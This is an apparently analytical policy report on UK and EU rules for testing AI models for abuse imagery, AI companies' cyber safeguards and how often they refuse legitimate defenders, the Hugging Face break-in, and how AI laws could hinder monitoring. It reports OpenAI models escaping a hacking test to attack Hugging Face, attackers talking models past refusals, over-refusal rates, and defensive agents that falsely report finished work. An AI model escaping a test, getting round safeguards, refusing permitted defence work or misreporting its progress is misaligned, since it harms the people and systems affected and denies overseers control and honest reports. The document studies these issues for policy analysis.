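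Developers could take other precautions, such as removing abuse images and pornography from the training data, blocking suspicious requests, and testing whether the model produced sexual images of adults. A model that can depict both children and sexual acts can probably combine them, so these tests give indirect evidence of whether it can produce abuse images. But they cannot show whether a safeguard against abuse images would stop a determined offender. In the earlier calculation, L is the extra protection that direct tests would add to these precautions.

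### How the new authorisation is meant to work

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on 29 April, lets ministers create a defence for authorised testers. The defence covers testing whether someone built or adapted a tool to create illegal material, and whether someone could use an ordinary tool to do so. Besides child abuse images, ministers can include extreme pornography and intimate images of adults created without their consent.

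The process has several steps:

1. Ministers draft regulations. They must consult the Scottish government and Northern Ireland's justice department about anything within those bodies' powers.
2. Both Houses of Parliament approve the regulations.
3. Ministers authorise particular testers and set conditions. Parliament does not vote on these decisions.
4. Ministers can change the conditions or suspend or withdraw an authorisation. The regulations may also provide for fees and for fines when testers break the conditions.

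The Home Office reasoned that testers and technology would change too quickly for Parliament to approve each authorisation, and that delays could leave gaps in testing.

When it announced the plan, the government named AI developers and charities such as the IWF as possible testers. Its memorandum says ministers could also authorise officials in their own departments. The Act sets no criteria for choosing testers and does not mention an appeal for anyone ministers turn down.

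The safeguards are not yet in place either. The government promised that a group of experts would help design ways of protecting sensitive data, preventing leaks of illegal images and looking after the researchers who have to see them. Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister, told the Lords in November 2025 that testing would be subject to "strict mandatory operational safeguards", according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament. However, under the Act, regulations "may" set conditions but do not have to, so the strength of the safeguards depends on what ministers write.

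The power to make regulations took effect on 29 June 2026, but it protects nobody until ministers use it, and they do not appear to have done so by early December. A developer who runs these tests without authorisation still faces the same legal risk as before.

### The new offences

The Act also makes it a crime to make, adapt, possess or supply a tool designed or adapted to create child abuse images, punishable by up to five years in prison. Previously the images were illegal, but a model specially trained to produce them was not. The government expects the offence to apply to people who adapt models for this purpose, not to the developers of the original models.

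Two related offences cover people who help others commit abuse. The Act extends the ban on manuals for child abusers to instructions for making abuse images with AI. It also sets a maximum of ten years in prison for running or moderating a website intending to facilitate child abuse.

The offence of possessing an image generator could also hinder researchers, who may need to study a model that offenders have been sharing. Parliament anticipated this and included defences for people who act to prevent or investigate crime, for the intelligence agencies and for Ofcom. Ministers can also extend the testers' defence to this offence. As of August 2026 they had not set a date for the ban to begin, so they still had time to authorise testers first. In the EU in 2020, by contrast, companies lost their legal cover before the derogation was ready.

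A separate offence, in force since June, covers making or supplying "nudification" tools, which produce fake nude pictures of real people. Developers have a defence if they took all reasonable steps to prevent people from using a tool on someone who had not consented. They can check those steps with adult volunteers, but they can't use children for the equivalent test, which is why testing for child abuse images needs special permission.

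### How much testing could achieve

The government cited a doubling of reports to show that the tests were urgent. The IWF acted on 426 reports of AI-made abuse material in the first ten months of 2025, up from 199 in the same months of 2024. But each report covers a whole webpage, and the number of AI-made images and videos on those pages fell from 6,459 to 5,560. The number in the most severe legal category still rose, from 2,621 to 3,086. Videos increased fastest. The IWF found 3,443 AI-made abuse videos in 2025, compared with about 13 in 2024, judging by the factsheet's figures.

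Tests should help most with models that a company runs on its own servers, because the company can fix a weakness for every user at once. But offenders often start with an open-weight model, whose parameters the developer has published so that anyone can run it. They then train their own copies on abuse images, and the original developer cannot fix those copies by testing. The IWF found one webpage with links to models that offenders had adapted to depict 128 named victims.

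Testing before release could still lead a developer to clean the training data, or to decide against publishing a model that is too easy to adapt, but the Act permits tests without requiring them. Some campaigners wanted the government to do more, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*. When an MP asked what effect compulsory testing would have, the technology minister Kanishka Narayan gave no assessment and replied that "no option is off the table" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

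On the other side of the calculation, e includes the danger that test images leak or that somebody uses testing as cover for making them. Both dangers are small if a few organisations test in secure facilities and delete the images promptly. They would be much larger if anyone could claim the defence after being caught. The case for vetting these testers is therefore stronger than the case for accrediting people who look for software flaws.

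### The position in the United States

US law lets companies scan for abuse images and requires them to report what they find to the national centre, but it doesn't require them to look. If it did, courts might treat the companies as agents of the police and throw out evidence they gathered without a warrant. Reports about European users also go to the centre, because many of the largest messaging companies are American.

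American law on AI-made child abuse images is less strict than British law in some respects. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a ban on images that only appear to show children, partly because no real child was involved in making them. Congress passed a narrower ban on obscene images the following year. In February 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin ruled that the Constitution protected a man's private possession of obscene AI-made images at home, but let the charges of producing and distributing them go ahead. *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) contrasts American and British law.

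These rulings do little to help AI developers, because testing a model means producing images, and US federal law has traditionally had no specific defence for safety tests. A British authorisation would not protect a company that ran the same test in California, where several leading developers are based.

### Deadlock and admission

Political inaction affects the EU and British exceptions differently. The EU derogation expires unless the European Parliament and EU governments agree to renew it, so a disagreement over details can end a permission that most of them support. A British tester's authorisation could last until ministers withdrew it, but ministers have not yet made the regulations needed for it to begin, so the old ban still applies.

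Any eligible messaging service could use the EU derogation if it met the published conditions, but AI model testers in Britain will need a minister's approval. A large AI company or an established charity will probably get it. A university team, a foreign developer or the volunteers who maintain an open-weight model may find it harder, especially if the fees are high. Ministers could reduce this problem by publishing clear criteria and explaining refusals.

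The EU's expiry date helps people who worry about surveillance by giving the European Parliament a regular chance to demand limits. Making the permission permanent would prevent another gap in April 2028 but would remove that chance. Under the governments' draft of the permanent law, the Commission would have to assess within three years whether compulsory scanning was necessary and feasible. The British Act sets no date on which the UK Parliament must reconsider the testing scheme.

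## AI companies' cyber safeguards and the Hugging Face investigation

British ministers have yet to authorise anyone to test AI models for abuse images, but the largest AI companies already run their own approval schemes for help with hacking. They restrict what their models will do for the public, then lift some restrictions for security professionals who can prove who they are. Because these are company policies rather than laws, a company can change them in days. In July 2026 the policies obstructed an American company's investigation of a break-in.

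### How companies limit help with hacking

Developers train their models to refuse requests that look like preparation for an attack. People keep finding wordings that get past this training, so companies also run classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block it when it looks dangerous. Companies switch off some of these classifiers for users who pass an identity check.

In July 2026 Anthropic blocked all users from using its models for ransomware or mass data theft. It also blocked exploiting flaws and building attack tools by default, but let defenders apply for access because this work has legitimate uses. Anyone can still ask the company's public models to review code, patch known flaws and sort through security alerts, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) reports that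 OpenAI's public models block most cybersecurity prompts.

Fable 5 returned after the June export order with more false alarms, some of them intentional. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes Anthropic as saying that a request "has to look very clearly safe" to get through.

Classifiers misclassify defensive work because defenders and attackers ask for the same things. Someone who asks how malicious software survives a restart may want to remove it or to copy it. An investigator who pastes in an intruder's commands sends the same text the intruder typed.

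Asking users why they want help does not solve this. In several recent breaches, attackers persuaded models that the work was legitimate and defensive, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026).

### What happened at Hugging Face

Between 9 and 13 July 2026 (dates from Fortune, 2026), AI agents broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models and datasets, and accessed some internal data and credentials. OpenAI (2026) later traced the attack to its own models, which had escaped from a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had reduced the models' usual refusals for the test.

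Hugging Face's responders had to work out what the agents had touched. The log held more than 17,000 events, including decoys, and most of the agents' actions had led nowhere. The responders wanted to use AI to rebuild the timeline, identify the exposed credentials and separate real damage from noise. The company says in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it first tried leading commercial models, which run on their providers' computers. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and exploit code.

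The responders switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own machines. With AI, they did in hours what would usually have taken days.

That saving came from using AI, so it does not measure the effect of the refusals. Hugging Face has not said how long it spent on the blocked requests or linked any extra damage to them. It was already investigating with open models when OpenAI's security team made contact. The delay may have been short, but this was partly luck, because GLM-5.2 had come out only a month earlier and Hugging Face had the hardware and staff to run it. A small hospital facing the same refusals might have had to read the log by hand.

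The evidence that safeguards blocked a useful measure is still good, because the same people gave the same task to a model without those filters and that model completed it. The evidence would be stronger if Hugging Face had named the models that failed. Without the names, outsiders cannot check how strict the filters were or whether verified access would have removed the problem.

Hugging Face wrote that the episode "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

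Others drew larger conclusions. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* that David Sacks wrote there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. A month earlier, he had defended the export order by arguing that Fable's safeguards were too easy to get around. Forlini also writes that Hugging Face used the Chinese model to detect the attack, and an article from the think tank CEPA credits the model with defusing the danger. Hugging Face itself says that its AI-based monitoring system raised the alarm and that GLM-5.2 only analysed the log.

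### How often models refuse defenders

The most detailed measurement comes from Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests to AI developers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,390 requests from a competition in which American student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request came from a defender with permission to do the work. The researchers used software to count how often three models refused.

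| Requests | Refused |
|---|---|
| All requests | 12.2% |
| To Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| To GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| To Llama 3.3, an open-weight model | 6.6% |
| With words such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| Without such words | 11.2% |
| Making a system harder to attack | 43.8% |
| Analysing malicious software | 34.3% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Analysing logs | 0% |

Students who said they were authorised were refused more often (21.8%) than those who did not (11.6%). The claim itself seems to have caused some of these refusals, because the rate fell to 13.7% when the researchers removed it and kept the technical request. Students could also have mentioned authorisation when asking for riskier things. The models may have learned that attackers often pretend to be authorised. That would make the extra refusals reasonable, but it would leave honest defenders with no good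 way to explain themselves.

The models were reacting to more than forbidden words. Campbell and colleagues trained programs to predict which requests the models had refused. Given one refused request and one accepted one, a program that used a numerical summary of their meaning picked out the refused one about 83% of the time. A program that looked only for attack words and claims of authorisation did so 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Telling defenders to avoid certain words will therefore help only a little.

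The 0% for logs probably reflects how the researchers sorted the requests, which would explain why it seems to contradict Hugging Face's experience. They put each request in the first category it matched, and logs came last. A request to analyse the log of a break-in would have counted as incident response, leaving mostly routine questions in the log category.

These rates are best treated as upper limits. The software counted vague answers as refusals, and in a sample of 200 answers it classified 50% as refusals, while human reviewers classified 35%. The size of the error across the whole study is unclear, because a random sample should have contained only about 24 refusals, not 100. Some refusals were also defensible. One student asked for a tool that would try default passwords on every web application on a network, which is an attack tool even if its purpose is training.

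All three models date from 2024, and the study doesn't report whether teams that met more refusals did worse in the competition.

FORTRESS, a benchmark that Scale AI published in 2025, scored models both for giving dangerous answers and for refusing harmless questions. It covered weapons, terrorism and crime, so it offers little direct evidence about cyber defence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14.1 out of 100 for danger and 21.8 for needless refusals, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 66.3 and 1.4. OpenAI's o1 scored 21.7 and 5.2, so it refused about a quarter as many harmless questions as Claude, and its danger score was only 7.6 points higher. Developers face a trade-off between the two errors, but some handle it better than others.

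There is less public evidence for newer models. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders faced high refusal rates from the leading models in August, but gives no figure. According to SecurityWeek, OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra declines 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement against attackers, but a model that refused everything would score 100%, so the figure doesn't show how often Astra refuses defenders.

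### Weighing blocked attackers against blocked defenders

Suppose a company's first check flags 10,000 requests as related to hacking, and 100 of them are malicious. A filter then stops 90% of the malicious requests and 5% of the rest. It blocks 90 requests from attackers and 495 from defenders, so about 85% of the requests it blocks are legitimate.

This sounds like a bad filter, but the count leaves out how much each block matters. If stopping one attacker prevents harm A, and blocking one defender causes harm D, the filter is worthwhile when

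90A > 495D

which means that A must be more than 5.5 times D. If a typical blocked defender loses two minutes rewording a question, and even one of the 90 attackers would have shut down a hospital, the filter easily passes. If many of the 495 are responders in the middle of an attack, it may not.

The answer also depends on what people do after the filter blocks them. An attacker who switches to another model and carries on has lost almost nothing, so the filter prevented almost nothing. Verification changes the numbers in the other direction:

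| | Attackers stopped | Defenders blocked | A must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | 90 | 495 | 5.5 × D |
| Four in five blocked attackers switch to another model | 18 | 495 | 27.5 × D |
| The company verifies four in five of the blocked defenders, and five attackers cheat their way in | 85 | 99 | 1.2 × D |

If four in five defenders could switch models as easily as the attackers in the middle row, the block would harm only 99 defenders and the threshold would return to 5.5. Open-weight models therefore reduce both the benefit of a filter and the harm it does. Critics who say that attackers will use another model should explain why defenders can't do the same. Sometimes there is a good reason, such as a company policy against Chinese software.

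The example assumes that every request comes from a different person, which makes the filter look more effective than it is. An attacker who rewords a request ten times, with a 10% chance of success each time, has about a 65% chance of getting through at least once. Human defenders can reword their requests too. Campbell and colleagues worry more about autonomous defensive agents, which may be refused halfway through a job, fail silently and report that they have finished.

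### Verified access and its gaps

OpenAI's scheme, Daybreak, began in May 2026 and builds on an earlier scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber. Applicants identify themselves and describe their work. *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that these checks will not prevent all misuse. Since trusted access launched, OpenAI has prohibited even verified users from stealing data, creating malicious software or testing systems without authorisation.

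OpenAI had brought Hugging Face into its scheme by 21 July, five days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. On 10 August, OpenAI split Daybreak into two tiers, which it announced in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* reports that Daybreak Blue covers malware analysis and incident response. That tier would therefore suit an investigation like Hugging Face's. Daybreak Red adds a specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, for confirming exploits and more advanced research. By September, OpenAI had approved about 2,000 organisations. After attacks on American water systems, it offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free use, along with Daybreak access and technical help.

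Anthropic had a single level of verified access until October 2026, when it introduced three:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it permits | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Authorised attacks that test an organisation's defences, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government |
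| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Individuals verify themselves with a government ID. Organisations must confirm that they use multi-factor login and replace their API keys (the passwords that programs use to reach the model) at least every seven days. For Red Team Access, organisations also need background checks on staff, and Anthropic asks for proof of experience, such as a professional certificate or a published flaw report.

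The scheme is much more open than the defence British ministers have planned for security researchers, because independent researchers and the volunteers who maintain free software can use its lowest tier. It would still have been too slow to help a company that applied after an attack began. Two days is quick for a background check, but the attack on Hugging Face lasted about four days. On business plans, an administrator then has to assign access to the right people before they can use it.

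Small organisations often hire outside responders to handle security incidents. A security firm's own approval does not cover its clients' systems, so it has to apply again for each service it offers. Anthropic aims to answer in about a week. Its classifiers can still block approved users because the company is still adjusting them.

Some honest defenders may not qualify. Anthropic considers whether a government could force an applicant to hand over its access, and it is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or the police. These are sensible questions about misuse, but the answers depend more on an applicant's country and customers than on its conduct.

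Anthropic also requires most verified users to let it keep their data so it can look for misuse. A company investigating a break-in may not want its stolen passwords stored anywhere else.

### Open-weight models as a fallback

Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 itself, which avoided the confidentiality problem by keeping the attackers' data and the credentials on its own systems. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that defenders in an active incident can't have tools that refuse to examine malicious code, or a provider that flags their account. Both complaints are fair, though he has an interest in making them because his company's business depends on open models.

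In *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng (2026) argues that open models make cyber defence easier and so increase safety. In *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, Sherman (2026) makes the narrower point that if the United States had banned Chinese models, Hugging Face would have been left with the ones that refused to help. Sherman accepts that a Chinese model could contain a hidden weakness, but wants policymakers to test which models are useful for defence before they restrict any.

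Attackers can download the same files. Soon after GLM-5.2 came out, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy it was to remove its restrictions, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* notes that developers cannot recall published weights. The same article reports that Papadatos, of the safety group SaferAI, thinks Delangue's claims about defence are overstated.

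In August, Z.ai postponed publishing the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)).

The value of a filter on a hosted model depends on how far open models lag behind it. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute found open-weight models trailing the best closed ones in hacking ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten. By that estimate, strict safeguards on a new model keep its abilities from most attackers for a few months. The Institute cautions that open models may not match the latest jumps in ability as quickly.

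Expert attackers may not have to wait even that long. Niels Provos, a former Google engineer, used older and open-weight models with his own software to find flaws that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had found. Uren (2026), in *Mythos Fallout, U.S. Government Weighs AI Model Regulation*, concludes that holding back the newest models probably achieves less than people hope. But safeguards can still matter a great deal against the much larger number of people who lack Provos's expertise and could not build such software.

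### The case for strict safeguards

In December 2026 the AI Security Institute published its tests of OpenAI's best models. It built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, had the design reviewed for security, and did not deliberately leave a way in. It then switched off the models' cyber safeguards, as its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 attempts without human help. The fastest attempt took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

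The network had no security staff to notice the intrusion, and a setup error gave the model a head start, so a well-defended company would be harder to attack. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation on real software and hardware, the slightly older GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none at the top level. Many real companies are easier targets than the top-level challenges. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the Zero Energy results by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now.

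These results raise A in the filter example. When an unrestricted model can break into a company for the price of a dinner, stopping one attacker justifies a lot of inconvenience to defenders, at least until open-weight models are as capable. The results also make verification mistakes more dangerous, because an attacker who lies to get into a trusted tier gains access to something closer to the model the Institute tested.

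The results do not justify every block. Analysing the log of a past attack usually helps an attacker less than a new exploit would, so companies could allow more of it at a lower risk. Some risk would remain, because an attacker could paste in his own failed commands and ask what went wrong. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment firm Baird, told Reuters that developers should keep their safeguards but replace uniform refusals with "controlled capability allocation". The new tiers are roughly an attempt to do this.

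Developers of open-weight models cannot allocate access in this way, and users can remove any filter they add. The Chinese developer Moonshot therefore had to limit misuse of Kimi K3.1 Pro before release, by removing cyberattack material from its training data. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The new model is still far better at hacking than the previous one, which scored 33%, and someone with a collection of attack material could probably train some of the missing skill back in. A hospital's responders also get the same weakened model as a criminal, and Moonshot can't restore the missing knowledge for them by checking their identity.

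## Which current and proposed AI rules could block monitoring or defence

A badly worded law can obstruct defenders for years, unlike an AI company's filters, which the company can rewrite in days. The European Union already has a general law on AI, members of the US Congress have proposed several, and older privacy and competition laws also apply to AI companies.

A conflict between one of these rules and a protective measure is documented if someone can show that the rule stopped or delayed the measure. It is plausible if the rule's wording covers the measure and no exception clearly applies, but nobody has shown an actual case. It is largely prevented if an exception already covers most protective uses. "Plausible" is a weak finding because it is easy to imagine a conflict with almost any rule.

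### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024 and amended in 2026, bans a few uses of AI. It sets conditions for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and medical triage, and places separate duties on developers of general-purpose models.

| Provision | Protective measure it could stop | Exception | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions at work and school | Noticing from a voice or face that someone is in danger | Medical and safety uses | Plausible for mental health, otherwise largely prevented |
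| Limits on sensitive data | Checking a system for racial bias | Permission for bias checks | Plausible for outside auditors, otherwise largely prevented |
| New assessment after a "substantial modification" | A quick safety fix | Changes planned in advance, and emergency permission | Plausible for medical devices, otherwise largely prevented |
| The Act's duties in general | Safety research | Research and testing before release | Largely prevented |

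#### Inferring emotions

Since February 2025 employers and schools in the EU may not use AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Guidelines from the European Commission limit the ban to systems that use biometric data, such as faces, voices and typing patterns. A company can therefore search the text of staff messages for signs of sabotage without breaching the ban, though it must still obey privacy law. Tiredness does not count as an emotion, so a haulage firm can use cameras to detect when drivers are falling asleep.

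Mental health monitoring is harder to justify because the medical exception is narrow under the guidelines and doesn't cover systems that detect burnout or depression at work. A university that wanted to use software to detect despair in students' voices could argue that saving lives is a safety reason, but it would be taking a legal risk.

The measure might not work anyway. The Act's preamble cites serious doubts about the science of emotion recognition, because people express the same feeling differently across cultures and situations. If those doubts are right, the ban removes little protection and keeps many people from being misjudged by software.

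#### Checking for bias

EU data protection law restricts the use of data about race, health, religion and other sensitive matters. But a company often needs such data to find out whether its system treats people unfairly. Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants from the majority and 20% of those from a minority who make up 5% of applicants. The overall error rate is 10.5%, close to the majority's rate, so the company will not see the problem unless it knows who belongs to the minority.

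The AI Act makes an exception to restrictions on sensitive data. Developers of high-risk systems may use such data when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias and artificial or anonymous data would not work. They must restrict access to the data and delete it afterwards. The 2026 amendments extended a similar permission to other AI systems.

One condition could still hinder independent audits, because it bars the developer from passing the data to other parties or letting them access it. The condition protects the people whose race or health is on record, but unless an auditor counts as working for the developer, the company may have to check itself.

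#### Reassessment after a safety fix

A high-risk system must pass an assessment before sale, and again after a substantial modification. A modification is substantial if the developer did not plan for it in the first assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. Say a hospital's triage software underrates heart attacks in women, and the developer retrains it. The retraining changes the software's accuracy, which is one of the Act's requirements. On a strict reading, the developer has to repeat the assessment before hospitals can use the safer version.

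The assessment should not take long for most high-risk uses, because developers carry it out themselves. Software that counts as a medical device usually has to be assessed by an outside body, which could take months. A developer can avoid the delay by describing likely fixes in the original paperwork. National authorities can also allow a particular system to be used before its assessment is finished, for exceptional reasons such as protecting life and health.

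The Act also requires a developer who discovers that a system breaks the rules to correct, disable or withdraw it immediately. Switching off the faulty software is always lawful, but it may leave the hospital with no triage software. Nobody has yet had to make this choice under the Act, because the 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for most uses and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

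#### Research and cyber defence

The Act does not cover research and testing before a product goes on sale, or models built and used solely for scientific research. A laboratory can therefore provoke a model into bad behaviour, or build a monitor and try it on recorded conversations, without meeting the high-risk requirements.

Tests in real conditions fall outside the second exemption. A company that wants to try a high-risk system on real people before release needs a plan, approval from a national authority and, in most cases, those people's consent. In countries that allow tacit approval, the plan counts as approved if the authority does not answer within 30 days. The US Senate's bill on planned burning would also treat silence as approval, but only after a year. Some friction is sensible here because tests can hurt outsiders, as happened to Hugging Face when OpenAI's models escaped from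 one.

The rules are lighter for cyber defence. AI that serves as a safety component of a power grid or water supply counts as high-risk, but the preamble excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. An electricity company can therefore install an AI system solely to detect intruders on its network without putting it through the high-risk assessment.

### The US bills of late 2026

By early December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three bills on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. None is law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how a model gets to market:

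| | Who tests the model | What happens before release |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators working inside the company | The model must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block it |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | The developer needs approval |
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards apply, but the government could block a dangerous model |

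The SAFE AI Act is the newest, and Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline in November and a discussion draft on 2 December (date from Targeted News Service).

#### Approval before release

Suppose a company has a new model that finds software flaws better than any other, and hospitals want to use it to repair their systems. Under the MONITOR Act, the company would need approval before hospitals could use it. Under the SAFE AI Act, evaluators would test the model even before the company used it internally. That could also delay monitoring, because a company might want to use its newest model to check its other AI agents for signs of sabotage. It could use an older model in the meantime, so it would lose only the newer model's advantage at detecting sabotage.

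The length of the delay would depend on the testers' capacity. In June 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, commenting on an earlier blueprint for checks before release, warned that such a check is effective only if the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, has enough staff and tools to keep pace with every frontier release. Otherwise, officials can approve models without adequate testing or make them wait. If five companies each submitted six models a year and the testers could assess 24, the backlog would grow by six a year, and after one year a new model would wait three months.

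The Institute also suggests that, because there are only about five frontier companies, government testing could be quicker and more independent than testing by a private industry built from scratch. This argument favours the SAFE AI Act over the other two.

Delaying a model to test it can still be justified. Suppose that for each month of delay, hospitals suffer 2 units of damage that the model would have prevented, and that testing has a 5% chance of catching a fault that would have caused 100 units. Testing prevents 5 units of damage on average, which justifies a delay of up to two and a half months. A three-month delay would do slightly more harm than good.

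#### The emergency route

The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary an emergency power to stop models. Rep. Sara Jacobs, one of the sponsors, describes it as a targeted power for cases of "serious and immediate danger" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). It would take effect almost at once, whereas most of the bill's other measures would start after 18 months. Neither the sponsors' announcement nor Hashim and colleagues' comparison mentions a fast route for releasing a defensive model, for example during a wave of attacks on hospitals.

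There is a good reason to treat wrongly delaying a model differently from wrongly releasing one. An official who wrongly holds a model back can release it the next week, but nobody can recall an open-weight model after publication. The danger is that officials will give too little weight to the harm from delay, as with drug lag. An official would take the blame if an approved model caused a disaster, but probably not for the security flaws that went unfixed while a good model was held back.

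An early text of the FRONTIER Act shows how drafting can encourage this. The July version, Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. It does not count catastrophes that the model would have prevented. Hazard definitions normally work this way, and officials could weigh the benefits separately, but the definition does not require them to. Trahan has since revised the bill.

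None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, so a model that passed the federal check might still have to wait for a state's approval. A conflict between release approval and defence is therefore plausible, but it cannot be documented yet because no company has gone through any of these procedures. The closest existing case is the June 2026 export order, which cut off defenders' access to two models without any such law.

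#### Limits on capability growth

The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, or what goes into developing them. CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that it could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

Such a limit could delay a defensive model, because a model that finds more flaws is usually more capable in general. Suppose the best open-weight models are six months behind the best American ones, and a limit delays the American companies by four months. If open-weight developers abroad continue at the same speed, defenders with access to the best models will be only two months ahead of attackers who use open weights. But the limit also delays when criminals can misuse the American model, and open-weight developers may slow down if they have been learning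 from it.

A ban on automated research could also stop AI systems from doing safety research on their own, such as checking other models for signs of deception. An exception for safety work would be hard to police, because a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. Hashim and colleagues do not mention such an exception. But CAISI would set the limits itself, so it could presumably loosen a harmful one without waiting for Congress.

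The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act is a milder bill that would require only monitoring, so it could neither delay a defensive model nor stop a dangerous one. It would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems research and develop their successors without human help, according to the office of Rep. George Whitesides, a co-sponsor. The bill responds to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

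#### Liability and review of security tools

The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which could discourage some defensive products. If an AI agent shuts down a hijacked computer that turns out to run a hospital's pharmacy, the developer may have to pay. But the hospital has a good claim to compensation, and a developer who expects to pay will test the agent more carefully. The Institute for Security and Technology argued in June that liability for severe harm, with no blanket protection from lawsuits, would make a regulator's other requirements effective. It added that the principle still had to be turned into a workable standard. Until that happens, developers have to guess how much care is enough.

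Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) suggest in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* that review boards could judge a new security model before its creators publish it, as institutions do for dangerous biology. They write that a model that could sabotage critical infrastructure by itself should stay unpublished, and that researchers should test it only in isolation.

Board review could delay the publication of penetration-testing tools. Happe and colleagues criticise the 2013 export controls for a similar effect, hindering researchers who shared flaws across borders. They also point out that a biology laboratory is expensive to set up, whereas anyone can use an existing AI model cheaply. A board might therefore hold up an academic's tool while attackers build something similar. Yet Happe and colleagues expect AI hacking tools to favour attackers in the short term, which is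 a reason not to release the most powerful ones. A conflict is plausible if boards review ordinary tools, and much less likely if they review only models like the one in the example.

### Privacy law and monitoring

In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs how AI companies scan conversations for misuse. It lets a company process personal data for a "legitimate interest" that the user's interests do not outweigh, and its preamble gives network security and fraud prevention as examples. An AI company can therefore search conversations for hacking attempts if it tells users, collects only the data it needs and deletes that data once the need has passed.

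Deletion requirements can hinder monitoring because some attacks are detectable only over time. Suppose there is one attacker for every 10,000 honest users, and an attacker is twice as likely as an honest user to make a certain kind of request. One such request raises the odds that a user is an attacker to 1 in 5,000, which is too low to justify an investigation. Ten independent requests from the same user multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and raise them to about 1 in 10. A monitor that keeps no record of past conversations would miss this pattern when the requests are spread across them.

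The GDPR largely avoids a general conflict with security monitoring. It sets no fixed number of days for keeping data, so a company that can explain why it needs a longer record may keep one. Contracts are often stricter than the law. Some business customers who want secrecy negotiate terms under which the AI company stores none of their data, which blocks the monitoring.

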